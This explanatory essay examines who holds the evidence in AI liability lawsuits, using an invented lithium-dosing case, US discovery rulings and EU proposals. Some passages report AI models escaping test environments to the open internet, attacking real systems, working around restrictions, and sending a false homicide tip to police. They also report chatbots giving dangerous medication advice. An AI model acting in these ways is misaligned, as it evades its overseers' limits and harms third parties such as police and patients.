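# Who holds the evidence in AI liability disputes

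## What must an injured person prove, and with what evidence?

AI liability law determines when a company must pay for harm caused by its AI system. Most of it is ordinary accident law, which in the United States means tort law (the law of wrongful harm to people or property) and in Europe means national equivalents of tort law together with EU rules on defective products. Under nearly all of these rules, the injured person has to prove her case, but in AI cases the company she is suing usually holds the records that would show what went wrong. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how a company can insist that the injured person justify her request for evidence while keeping the material she would need to justify it.

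In an invented case, a woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder misses several doses, asks a health app how to catch up, and gets a schedule that doubles her daily amount for six days. On the fifth day an ambulance takes her to hospital with lithium poisoning, which permanently damages her balance and speech. The app company pays for access to a model that a larger AI company trained. If the woman sues, she is the claimant, the app company is the deployer, and the AI company is the developer. She has her pill bottles, her hospital file, and screenshots of the schedule and two of her questions. The two companies have the rest of the evidence, including the full log of the conversation and records of any tests they ran before release.

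Families have already brought suits much like this one. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died of a seizure. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in October 2026, alleging that the chatbot had designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers an earlier suit over a college student who overdosed after allegedly taking the chatbot's advice on mixing Xanax and kratom. OpenAI both trains the model and runs the app, so these families face a single company that holds the records, whereas the woman with lithium poisoning faces two companies that can blame each other.

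### Negligence and product liability

An injured person can sue mainly in strict product liability or in negligence, and claimants often do both. The complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), for example, pleads design defect and failure to warn under each theory.

To succeed in negligence, an injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it through careless conduct, and that the breach caused her damage. Product liability depends on the condition of the product, so she does not have to prove that the seller was careless. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) says that under American law she must show that a commercial seller sold her a product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused her injury. A company can also dispute whether its chatbot is a product. The Superior Court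 of California's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups several suits against OpenAI under that title, but the title is not a ruling that a chatbot is a product.

| What she must prove | What she holds | What the companies hold |
|---|---|---|
| Duty (negligence): the company owed her reasonable care | The app's advertising and terms of use, which anyone can read | Little that matters |
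| Breach (negligence): the company fell short of that care | The bad schedule | Test results, complaints from other users, the reasoning behind the decision to release |
| Defect (product liability): the product was unsafe when sold | Screenshots of one bad answer | The model version that gave it, and any record of how often it gives others like it |
| Causation (both routes) | Her hospital file, her pill count, her own testimony | The full conversation, and records bearing on why the answer came out as it did |
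| Damage (both routes) | Medical bills, wage slips, her doctors | Almost nothing |

The injured person has little trouble proving damage. Duty is mostly a question of law, which the judge generally decides, as Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* explains. By default, the defendant must take the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Doctors generally owe their patients a stricter duty, which may be why Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

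Breach is much harder to prove, and the woman's screenshots are nearly useless for it, because even a careful company can release a model that occasionally gets a dose wrong. She has to show what a reasonable company would have done about lithium questions, such as refusing them or testing the answers against a pharmacist's, and that this company did less.

Defect looks easier to prove, because nobody's conduct is at issue. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) give the European test as the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and one could argue that the public expects a health app not to poison people. American claimants may also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced the danger. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider that burden huge for a complex AI system, and sometimes more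 than a victim can meet. If the developer has since updated or retired the model, the version that answered the claimant may also no longer be available to examine.

The woman must prove two causal links. The first runs from the schedule to the poisoning. If she had also taken ibuprofen for a sore back that week, the companies would blame the ibuprofen, because it raises lithium levels. Toxicologists can argue about that using her hospital file, which she holds. The second link, which people often overlook, runs from the company's failing to the schedule. In negligence she must show that the injury would not have happened *but for the breach*, so showing that the AI's answer caused it is not enough. If the breach was a skipped safety test, she has to prove that the test would have exposed the error and that the developer would then have fixed it. The companies hold nearly all the evidence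 on both points. She must also show that the injury was foreseeable enough for the law to hold them responsible for it (lawyers call this proximate cause), which should be easy with a doubled dose of lithium.

The missing records may not help her case. The full log might contain a warning to ring her doctor first, which she did not screenshot, or show that she typed in the wrong tablet strength.

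Even access to every record would not settle the matter. Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They assumed a cooperative defendant who hands over documentation, training data and logs, and asked what an expert would still struggle to prove. They found serious obstacles, because such systems learn statistical associations instead of causes, people cannot easily read their inner workings, and their behaviour in new situations is hard to predict. Some also keep learning after release. A chatbot case is easier in one respect, because a jury can read the harmful output, but explaining why the model produced it is as hard as explaining why a drone took a wrong turn.

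### Who loses when the evidence is even

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be decided at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

Sometimes the evidence on both sides is equally strong, and the burden of persuasion decides who wins. This happened in the US Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Michael Santoro hurt his back and neck at work. Within a few months doctors found nerve cancer, and he died shortly afterwards. His widow claimed benefits, arguing that the work injury had disabled him and caused his death. The administrative judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for her under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, which resolved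 ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the rule violated a federal statute that puts the burden of persuasion on the person seeking the award, so she lost the award even though the evidence had not changed.

That was a benefits claim, but an injured person who sues in tort normally bears the burden of persuasion too. The burden of production, however, can shift. Massachusetts judges had recognized by 1833 that once a party makes out a basic case, the opponent must answer with evidence, while the burden of persuasion stays where it started. So if the woman offers enough evidence for a jury to find a defect, the developer should respond with its own, but she still loses if the jury cannot decide between them.

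In American civil cases, an injured person must by default prove their claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the US Supreme Court defended this standard because it lets both sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion". The workers in that case wanted their employer held to a stricter standard, partly because the employer controlled much of the evidence. The Court unanimously refused, reasoning that employers have a similar advantage in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard applies.

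The ruling concerned a federal wage statute, and tort law is mostly state law, so it would not bind a state court hearing the lithium case. It is still a fair sign that American judges will not change the standard of proof just because one side has the files. However, the wage law already placed the burden of proof on the employer for the disputed point, so a legislature can shift the burden without changing the standard.

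Continental European courts often apply a stricter standard, at least in doctrine. A German judge, for instance, must be fully and personally convinced that a fact is true. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, an economic comparison of the two traditions, calls the continental standard "higher but somewhat imprecise". It suggests the standards differ because the American rule may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, while the continental rule puts more weight on avoiding wrong judgments. It is less clear how much more certainty continental judges demand in practice, but a claimant whose evidence makes her case about 60 per cent likely should win in California and might lose in Germany.

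### Where a case can fail

An American lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the claimant states what happened and which legal rules it broke. She has to state facts, but she doesn't have to prove them yet. The woman's lawyer can describe the schedule in detail but can only guess at how the developer tested its model.

The companies will probably move to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, which in federal court must also be plausible. An unsupported assertion that the developer was careless may not survive. Claimants sometimes get past this stage with documents they already have. Cen and colleagues describe a suit that patients' families brought against the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm used to decide who should receive care after a hospital stay. The families had the company's own policies,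 in which it promised that physicians would make those decisions, and their contract claim went ahead on the basis of that promise.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Here the claimant faces a circular problem that Cen and colleagues describe. She cannot show that she needs the records without knowing roughly what is in them, and the company need not produce them until she has shown the need. They found 24 proceedings in which someone sought the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program that prosecutors use, and the court declined to order its disclosure in 21 of them. A program used for criminal evidence differs from a dosing app, so the ratio is only a loose guide. They also warn that a developer that is not a party to the suit has stronger protection against having to hand over its files, so the woman in the lithium case would be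 unwise to sue only the app company.

After discovery, a company can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. To meet her burden of production at this stage, the woman needs evidence of breach that a reasonable jury could accept. Without it, her negligence claim ends, however badly she was hurt.

She will also need at least two experts, one on lithium and one on machine learning. In federal court, the judge must examine an expert's qualifications and methods before the expert can testify to a jury. A toxicologist with a hospital file should pass. A machine-learning expert who has never had access to the model, or lacks the computing power to test it properly, will have a much weaker method to defend.

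Few of these disputes reach a verdict. Many of the cases that Cen and colleagues examined ended or settled before trial, and where courts forced disclosure, clear flaws in the system often led to a settlement. Because they looked for disputes over access, their work cannot show what share of all AI lawsuits end this way. It does suggest that the ruling on disclosure often determines the outcome, since both sides base a settlement's value on what they expect the records to show.

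### American discovery and European disclosure

American discovery has its obstacles, but it gives parties broad access to evidence. A party can demand material that is relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs, including internal emails it did not know existed, and can question the other side's employees under oath before trial. Much of continental Europe has nothing comparable. A party there traditionally proves its case with its own evidence, and a court will usually order the opponent to produce a document only if the particular document is identified. A claimant in Lyon or Munich may not even know that a test report on lithium answers exists. To compensate, continental systems have tended to shift the burden of proof more readily than common law courts do, through presumptions and outright reversals.

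This is why the European debate about AI turned so quickly to disclosure orders and presumptions. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, contained both. The think tank cep thought the disclosure duty might benefit companies too, because a person who can see the evidence before suing may find that she has no case. But it doubted that the EU had the legal power to impose either measure.

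The law has four broad ways to respond when one side holds the evidence. A court can compel disclosure. It can punish a party that lost or destroyed evidence it should have kept. It can presume a fact, such as a defect, and leave the company to disprove it. Or the law can drop the need to prove fault, as American courts did for defective products from the 1960s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), that change made it substantially easier for injured people to recover damages. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible. The woman would then not have to prove fault, such as a skipped test or a careless manager, but she would still have to prove that the schedule, and not the ibuprofen, put her in hospital.

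## What records does an AI developer hold, and what can they prove?

When the woman with lithium poisoning asked her question, the health app sent it to the model with hidden instructions written by the app company, called a system prompt, and probably her earlier messages. The model then generated its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Smaller programs called safety classifiers may have screened the question or the answer for danger. Each of these steps can leave a record, and so can the months of training and testing before the model's release. Together, the two companies could hold eight kinds of records relevant to her claim.

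| Record | What it contains | What it could prove in the lithium case |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and agent logs | Every message, with the time and model version; for an AI agent, also each action it took | Causation: whether she typed the right tablet strength, and whether the answer included a warning |
| System prompt and settings | The hidden instructions, how much randomness the software allows, which safeguards were on | Breach: whether the app company told the model to refuse dosing questions. Also which company was at fault |
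| Safety-classifier flags | Which messages a classifier marked as risky, and what happened next | Breach: whether the companies had a warning and ignored it |
| Saved model versions | A copy of the model as it stood at each release | Defect: how often that version gives dangerous schedules |
| Training and fine-tuning data | The text the model learned from, including examples written or rated by people | Breach: whether anyone checked the medical examples |
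| Test results | Scores, transcripts and outside testers' reports | Breach: whether anyone tested lithium questions. Causation: whether a test would have caught the error |
| Internal messages about the release | Emails, meeting notes, launch approvals | Breach: what managers knew, and why they went ahead |
| Weights and activations | The numbers that make up the model, and the values they produce as it handles a message | In principle, why the model doubled the dose; in practice, very little so far |

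The log is usually the most useful of these, because it proves what she asked and what the model answered. A developer can also search its logs in bulk, which no claimant can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched for tests in which a model had reached the open internet by mistake. The search found four incidents. A similar search of health conversations could show how many other people received a doubled dose of lithium, and whether any of them complained before the woman fell ill.

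A developer can hold a log without having read it, though. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, as Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress pointed out in a letter to the company. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Someone injured during those months could prove that the evidence was on the company's servers, but would still have to argue that a reasonable company would have looked sooner.

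A classifier flag can help with that argument, because it may show that somebody received a warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If the app company ran a similar classifier for drug doses, an unanswered flag on the woman's conversation would be strong evidence of breach. A missing flag proves much less, since the classifier may have been off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had such a gap.

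Training data is weak evidence of what caused a particular answer. If the woman's expert found a web page with a wrong lithium table in the data, that would prove the page was there, but the model also learned from a vast number of other passages, many of them with the right dose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, covers methods for estimating how much particular training examples influenced an output, but such an estimate doesn't prove that the page caused the answer. The data would be better evidence of breach, for instance if it showed that the developer had trained the model on medical answers that no pharmacist had checked.

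### Why screenshots and the public model are weak evidence

The woman's screenshots prove that the model gave her a dangerous schedule once, but not that it does so often, because the same question can produce different answers. At each step a language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software typically picks among the likelier ones partly at random. Her expert could type the same question into the app a hundred times and never see the doubled dose again. The developer would present that as a sign that the model is safe, though the error may just be rare.

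The expert would probably be testing a different system anyway. Even if the developer has not replaced the model, the app company may have rewritten its system prompt, perhaps because of her accident. She captured only two of her questions, so nobody outside the companies can reconstruct the model's full input. Testing the developer's own public chatbot would be even worse, because its system prompt differs from the app's.

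Companies also sometimes change what users get without telling them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" after a backlash over a silent downgrade of its Fable 5 model. A customer comparing answers from before and after such a change might notice that they differed without realising that the company had changed anything.

### Seven kinds of access, and when one can replace another

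Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies have and their opponents usually lack:

- models, including their weights, their activations and the ability to query them
- data, from the original training text to human feedback
- documentation, which covers design decisions and what people in the organisation knew
- logs and other traces of the system in use
- expertise
- compute, meaning the computing power to run tests or retrain a model
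- infrastructure, meaning the in-house tools for developing and analysing models

People talk much less about expertise, compute and infrastructure than about the records, and Cen and colleagues think this is a mistake. The model's weights would be useless to the woman's lawyer without the computers to run them. Without an expert, she might not know which records to ask for.

They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that refuses to hand over its source code might supply design documents and internal test results, or let an expert test the system under supervision. If it objects to handing over documents instead, access to the model, data and logs may support many of the same conclusions. The two sides can then negotiate over what would be enough to settle the disputed point. A company might accept a substitute that costs more to use if it protects the material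 the company most wants to keep secret.

This works well for some of what the woman has to prove. She doesn't need the weights to show that the schedule was more than a one-off error. Her expert could run the logged conversation through the same model version again, which is called replay, or the companies could search their logs for other lithium questions. The search might produce better evidence, because the logs contain what real patients asked.

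A company's own description of its system is a weaker substitute for the code itself. Cen and colleagues give the example of FST, a DNA-analysis program whose source code was released under a court order. An audit of the code found that the program left out certain weakly informative parts of the DNA evidence, which nobody could have learned from the documentation. This omission later turned out to exaggerate the likelihood of guilt.

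Public safety reports have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 summarises tests of the model's safeguards and autonomous behaviour, but the summary is only as reliable as those tests. In February 2026 the company published a report rating the risk from its models as very low. The Next Web reports that the company later corrected the rating to low because it had overlooked platforms on which contractors were chatting with unfiltered models. Before the correction, a claimant using the February report would have relied on an error that the company had not yet noticed.

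No other record can substitute for internal messages when the disputed fact is what a manager knew. Suppose a tester wrote to the head of product in May that the model sometimes doubled lithium doses, and the head of product replied that the launch could not wait. The model would behave the same way if neither of them had written anything, so testing it could not reveal the exchange. The logs might show that users had complained, and a classifier record might show that an alert had reached someone's inbox, but neither would show that the head of product understood the danger and went ahead. To prove that, the woman needs the messages, or testimony from the people who wrote and read them. Cen and colleagues say that documentation gives insights that are "difficult to infer", and that companies generally treat it as highly confidential for that reason.

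How much a company's internal messages matter depends on what a plaintiff is trying to win. Negligence can rest on what a reasonable company would have known, so an expert can provide strong evidence of it without those messages by showing that a simple test exposes the error. A product liability claim may not need them either. They matter more for punitive damages, which American courts generally reserve for conduct much worse than carelessness. A message showing that a manager knew about the error is often the best evidence of such conduct.

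### What nobody knows

Some questions would stay open even if both companies handed over everything. An engineer asked under oath why the model doubled the dose could honestly answer that nobody knows. As Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Developers can save every weight and, if they choose, the activations behind a particular answer. But mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to work out what those numbers mean, cannot yet give a court a dependable account of why a model produced a particular answer.

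In the lithium case, the woman's lawyer would want to ask why the model wrote "two tablets" where "one tablet" was right. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, a study from April 2026, comes closest to addressing that question. It takes realistic failures and looks inside the model for whatever made a wrong word more likely than a better one. The method gave informative signals for certain classes of failure, but the study found it "not universally effective".

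Even an informative signal may not identify a cause. Researchers can find that some internal activity tends to accompany dosing errors without showing that changing the activity changes the answers. It is harder still to show that a particular change would have produced a safe schedule in this one conversation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence, and that researchers often describe correlations in language that only the stronger evidence would justify. An opposing lawyer could easily exploit this, because negligence also depends on what would have happened in one particular case.

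Two competent experts might also reach opposite conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested circuit discovery, a technique that searches for the small part of a network that produces a behaviour. Mahale applied it to one simple language task in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards, using thousands of combinations of settings, all drawn from published work. Mahale then turned each result into the kind of statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Among the 7,561 runs that produced a statement, 73 per cent of randomly chosen pairs disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. Standardising the most influential setting reduced disagreement only to 59 per cent.

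The explanations still agreed with each other more often than random circuits of the same size did. Mahale also stresses that the study covers one model and one task, so larger models might give steadier results. Testing this would take a lot of computing, however. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of analysis tool for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and that the most detailed methods can be impractical for the largest models. Methods that need less computing often give only a coarse picture.

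More computing power would not necessarily settle the disagreements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces them to the basic problem that many incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues give an example from networks trained on a type of algebra problem. One team explained how the networks solved the problems, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Newer methods have not yet removed the difficulty. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which introduces one, describes its own explanations of a model's behaviour as incomplete.

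Finding the right information inside a model may not win the case either, as a medical experiment shows. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026) tested two fairly small models on 400 case descriptions that physicians had assessed, 144 of which involved a hazard. The models' internal activity separated the hazards from the harmless cases almost perfectly, but their written answers missed many of the hazards. The four correction methods in the study fixed a minority of the errors at best, and one of them fixed none, even though it identified 3,695 features associated with hazards.

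In the lithium case, a finding like that could help either side. The woman's lawyer could tell the jury that the model already contained the right dose, and the developer could reply that no one knew how to make the model give it reliably. I think that reply would be weaker than it sounds, because the app could have sent every lithium question to a pharmacist.

Interpretability could still support a case. The woman does not need certainty to win, and Barez and colleagues regard a carefully tested explanation as the best one that current evidence supports. But they warn against treating it as sufficient evidence, and recommend combining it with tests of the model's behaviour. Those tests can sometimes identify causes more directly. In its September 2026 assessment of the incidents described above, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because its instructions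 called them a simulation. The company edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still attacked. If the woman did type the wrong tablet strength, an expert could correct it in the log, rerun the model and see whether it still produces the dangerous schedule. The expert would need the full log and the old model, which only the companies have.

### When the injured person does not know an AI was involved

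The woman at least knows she was using an AI, but people harmed by an AI agent, which can fill in forms or send messages by itself, may not know an AI was involved.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The message began "I may have information regarding this case" and mentioned a sighting of someone "matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the web page contained no description of the killer.

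The Philadelphia police had the fake murder tip from an Anthropic AI model in their own records, but it was marked as spam and nobody had passed it to investigators. They learned where it came from only because Anthropic told them. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company discovered the incident on September 28 and alerted the police on October 7. The police called this an unacceptable "two-month delay", though the alert came 81 days after the tip.

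Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the incident on October 9, along with cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions. The company said it had notified each government agency involved and that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

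There is no sign that the tip hurt anyone. A more convincing one might have sent detectives to an innocent person's door, and that person would have had no reason to suspect an AI company. Anthropic held the evidence that would have mattered most, including the instructions it had given the model. Bot Mutiny reports that these instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A claimant could argue that the omission was careless, but she could not have learned of it from the police's copy of the tip.

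Someone who suspects that software was involved in a decision may still be unable to find out what it did. Cen and colleagues describe *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a dispute over a decision Canadian immigration officers made using a program called Chinook. The program condensed each application into a spreadsheet row and offered officers ready-made reasons for refusal. The government maintained that it only displayed information. The department deleted the spreadsheets every day, and the court decided that the officers' working notes and a related risk indicator were not relevant. The applicant therefore could not check whether the officer had seen enough of the application to judge it fairly.

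## How do American courts decide what a developer must hand over?

To see any test results, the woman with lithium poisoning would have to write a complaint that survives a motion to dismiss, ask the right company for the right records, and overcome that company's objections. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern these steps in federal court. State courts have their own rules, which often resemble the federal ones but can differ on important points. For example, California, where families are suing OpenAI, has never adopted the federal test for whether a complaint can proceed.

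### Getting past the complaint

For fifty years, federal judges let a complaint proceed unless it was clear that no set of facts could support it. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused telephone companies of agreeing not to compete, based mainly on the fact that the companies had stayed out of each other's territories. The Court reasoned that each company could have decided to stay out on its own, and held that a complaint must state enough facts to make the claim plausible. It did so partly because it worried that the cost of discovery would push companies to settle even weak claims. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court confirmed that the test applies to all federal civil suits. A judge now disregards bare conclusions and asks whether the remaining facts support a reasonable inference that the defendant is liable.

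Critics think this test is unfair when the defendant holds the facts. Cen and colleagues cite the law professor Alexander Reinert, who argues that it shuts out valid claims because claimants need specific facts to get discovery but can often find those facts only in the defendant's files.

Still, an outsider can sometimes gather enough evidence for a case to go ahead. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday over its AI hiring tools, had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made his claim of automated discrimination plausible. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners suing the insurer State Farm, relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders. In the survey, white customers were nearly a third more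 likely to have a claim processed within a month, and Black customers were 39 per cent more likely to have to send extra paperwork. Part of their suit went ahead.

The woman in the lithium case has better evidence at this stage, since her screenshots show the dangerous schedule. They would probably be enough for a defect claim to survive. For a negligence claim, her lawyer would also want evidence about the companies' conduct. Published research showing that chatbots often get lithium doses wrong would help, because it would suggest that a careful company would have checked.

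### Relevance and proportionality

Under Rule 26(b)(1), a party can obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. Several of these factors would favour the woman, because she has a permanent injury and the companies have almost all the information.

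Relevance depends on which legal claim the plaintiff brings. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), a suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict program, the families' surviving contract claims concern the insurer's promise that clinicians would make coverage decisions. On March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records from its internal AI Review Board and documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. She refused the families the program's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines because she was not persuaded that these were relevant to a contract claim; she did not rely on trade secrecy.

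Cen and colleagues overstate the families' success by listing everything else in that dispute as granted. Elkins also refused requests for the company's overall finances, for internal investigations into its other AI tools, and for documents on whether nH Predict met accepted medical standards.

That last category would be hard to call irrelevant in the lithium case if the woman pleads negligence or a design defect, because the medical guidelines behind the app are central to those claims. Her lawyer should therefore consider which records she needs before choosing which claims to bring.

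Judges often settle arguments about proportionality by ordering a sample. UnitedHealth said that naming everyone involved in ending patients' coverage would mean identifying thousands of employees, so Elkins ordered it to name those involved in 300 patients' cases. A judge in the lithium case could similarly order the developer to hand over a few hundred conversations about lithium instead of every health conversation on the app.

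A company's own publications can help it avoid handing over data. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors against the developer of the Llama models, the judge refused access to the raw data behind Meta's fine-tuning sets. He relied on a technical paper in which Meta described that data as "massive compared to the datasets actually used". As Cen and colleagues point out, Meta wrote the passage to explain why it preferred a small number of good examples, not to estimate the cost of a lawsuit.

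Even a party that wins an order does not get the documents quickly. Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company then got another month to produce tens of thousands of documents, after citing the volume and complexity of nearly a decade of records. On September 1, almost three years after the families sued, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota again extended deadlines, this time for the families' experts.

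### Asking the right company

Under Rule 34, one party to a lawsuit can ask another to produce documents and data, or to let it inspect and test them, but only if they are in the other party's "possession, custody, or control". With AI services, it can be hard to tell who controls the data.

Mobley's lawyers wanted to know how Workday's tools had scored other applicants. That information is on Workday's servers, but it belongs to the employers that use the software. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand, so it did not have control of the data. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes the contract term behind the ruling, under which each customer "owns all right, title and interest"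 in its content. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to resolve the matter together.

The two companies in the lithium case could each refer the woman to the other in the same way. Her conversation might be on the developer's servers but belong to the app company under a contract. She should ask both companies for the conversation and the contract.

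A plaintiff who has not sued the developer needs a subpoena under Rule 45. A judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. If it demands trade secrets, the judge can cancel it unless the plaintiff shows a substantial need that she cannot reasonably meet in another way. The judge must also protect the developer from significant expense. Getting an answer can take months. In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the court paused subpoenas to seven outside companies in April 2024 while it considered an objection from State Farm, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

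### Trade secrets, privilege and cost

A company cannot usually keep a record out of a lawsuit just by calling it a trade secret. Rule 26(c) allows a judge, for good cause, to issue a protective order under which the company reveals the secret only in a specified way. Typically, only the other side's lawyers and experts can see the material, and they can use it only for that case. Teachers in Houston got partial access on such terms when they challenged a secret program that scored their performance. Their expert saw some of the source code but could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the others.

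Lawyer-client privilege is a much bigger obstacle, because a judge generally cannot override it just because the other side needs the material. Workday has used it successfully. In the May 2026 dispute, Workday acknowledged that its lawyers had directed bias testing but argued that the data was privileged. Judge Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already denied a request for data used to evaluate bias in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), accepting Workday's statement that "no such data exists". The two requests may have covered different data, so the statements do not necessarily conflict.

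The privilege normally protects what people tell their lawyers, not the underlying facts. Favro, in *AI Governance*, calls it striking that Beeler extended the privilege to a dataset. She accepted that the data had some value as evidence, but reasoned that Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice, so disclosing it could reveal their thinking. The plaintiffs did get other records, including reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

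Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, conclude that companies should run bias tests under lawyers' direction. An AI developer could try the same with tests of drug doses. It should have a harder time, because developers normally test a model to decide whether to release it, which is a business purpose. Beeler's ruling depended on Workday's assurance that its testing had no such purpose, and other judges do not have to follow her ruling. But if the tactic works, the woman could lose the best evidence of what the developer knew.

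The party that produces records normally pays the cost. The leading case on exceptions is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), in which an employee suing for discrimination wanted emails that the bank had stored on backup tapes. Restoring the tapes was expensive and nobody knew what was on them. The judge ordered the bank to restore five as a sample, found that they contained relevant emails, and made the employee pay a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching the rest. A court could take the same approach to replay. If the first hundred runs produced another doubled dose, the developer would find it hard to argue that further runs were a waste of money.

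### The circular problem

These rules work only if a claimant can explain why she needs a record before she has seen it. Often she can't, for the reason given earlier. Even if she can, the company may argue that its secrets deserve protection however good her reasons are. Cen and colleagues call this combination the "privatization of proof".

In *Huskey*, for example, the plaintiffs alleged that State Farm used software to sort suspicious claims from simple ones. A hearing in February 2024 showed that they did not know whether such software existed. The magistrate judge did not know either, and wrote that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the tools.

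That phase produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that State Farm had nearly two dozen tools. But according to Cen and colleagues, its lawyers objected whenever witnesses were asked how the tools worked, because the judge had put those questions off until later. State Farm then asked to move straight to deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action, arguing that the existing record showed it could not. The court refused in June 2025 and ordered the second phase. Discovery was continuing in February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued.

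The longest record of such disputes comes from the criminal cases over TrueAllele, the DNA program in the survey mentioned earlier. Courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of 24 proceedings. The test for scientific evidence made little difference, though Cen and colleagues had thought it might. Courts using the *Frye* standard, under which they mainly consider whether experts accept a method, refused in 12 of 13 cases. State courts using the *Daubert* standard, under which they also consider whether the method can be tested, refused in all three. In the only federal case in the survey, the court ordered disclosure.

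In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code. It reasoned that the defence expert did not need the code because she already understood the method from patents and published articles. She would have struggled to justify her request without being able to describe the method, but the court treated her understanding of it as a reason to refuse.

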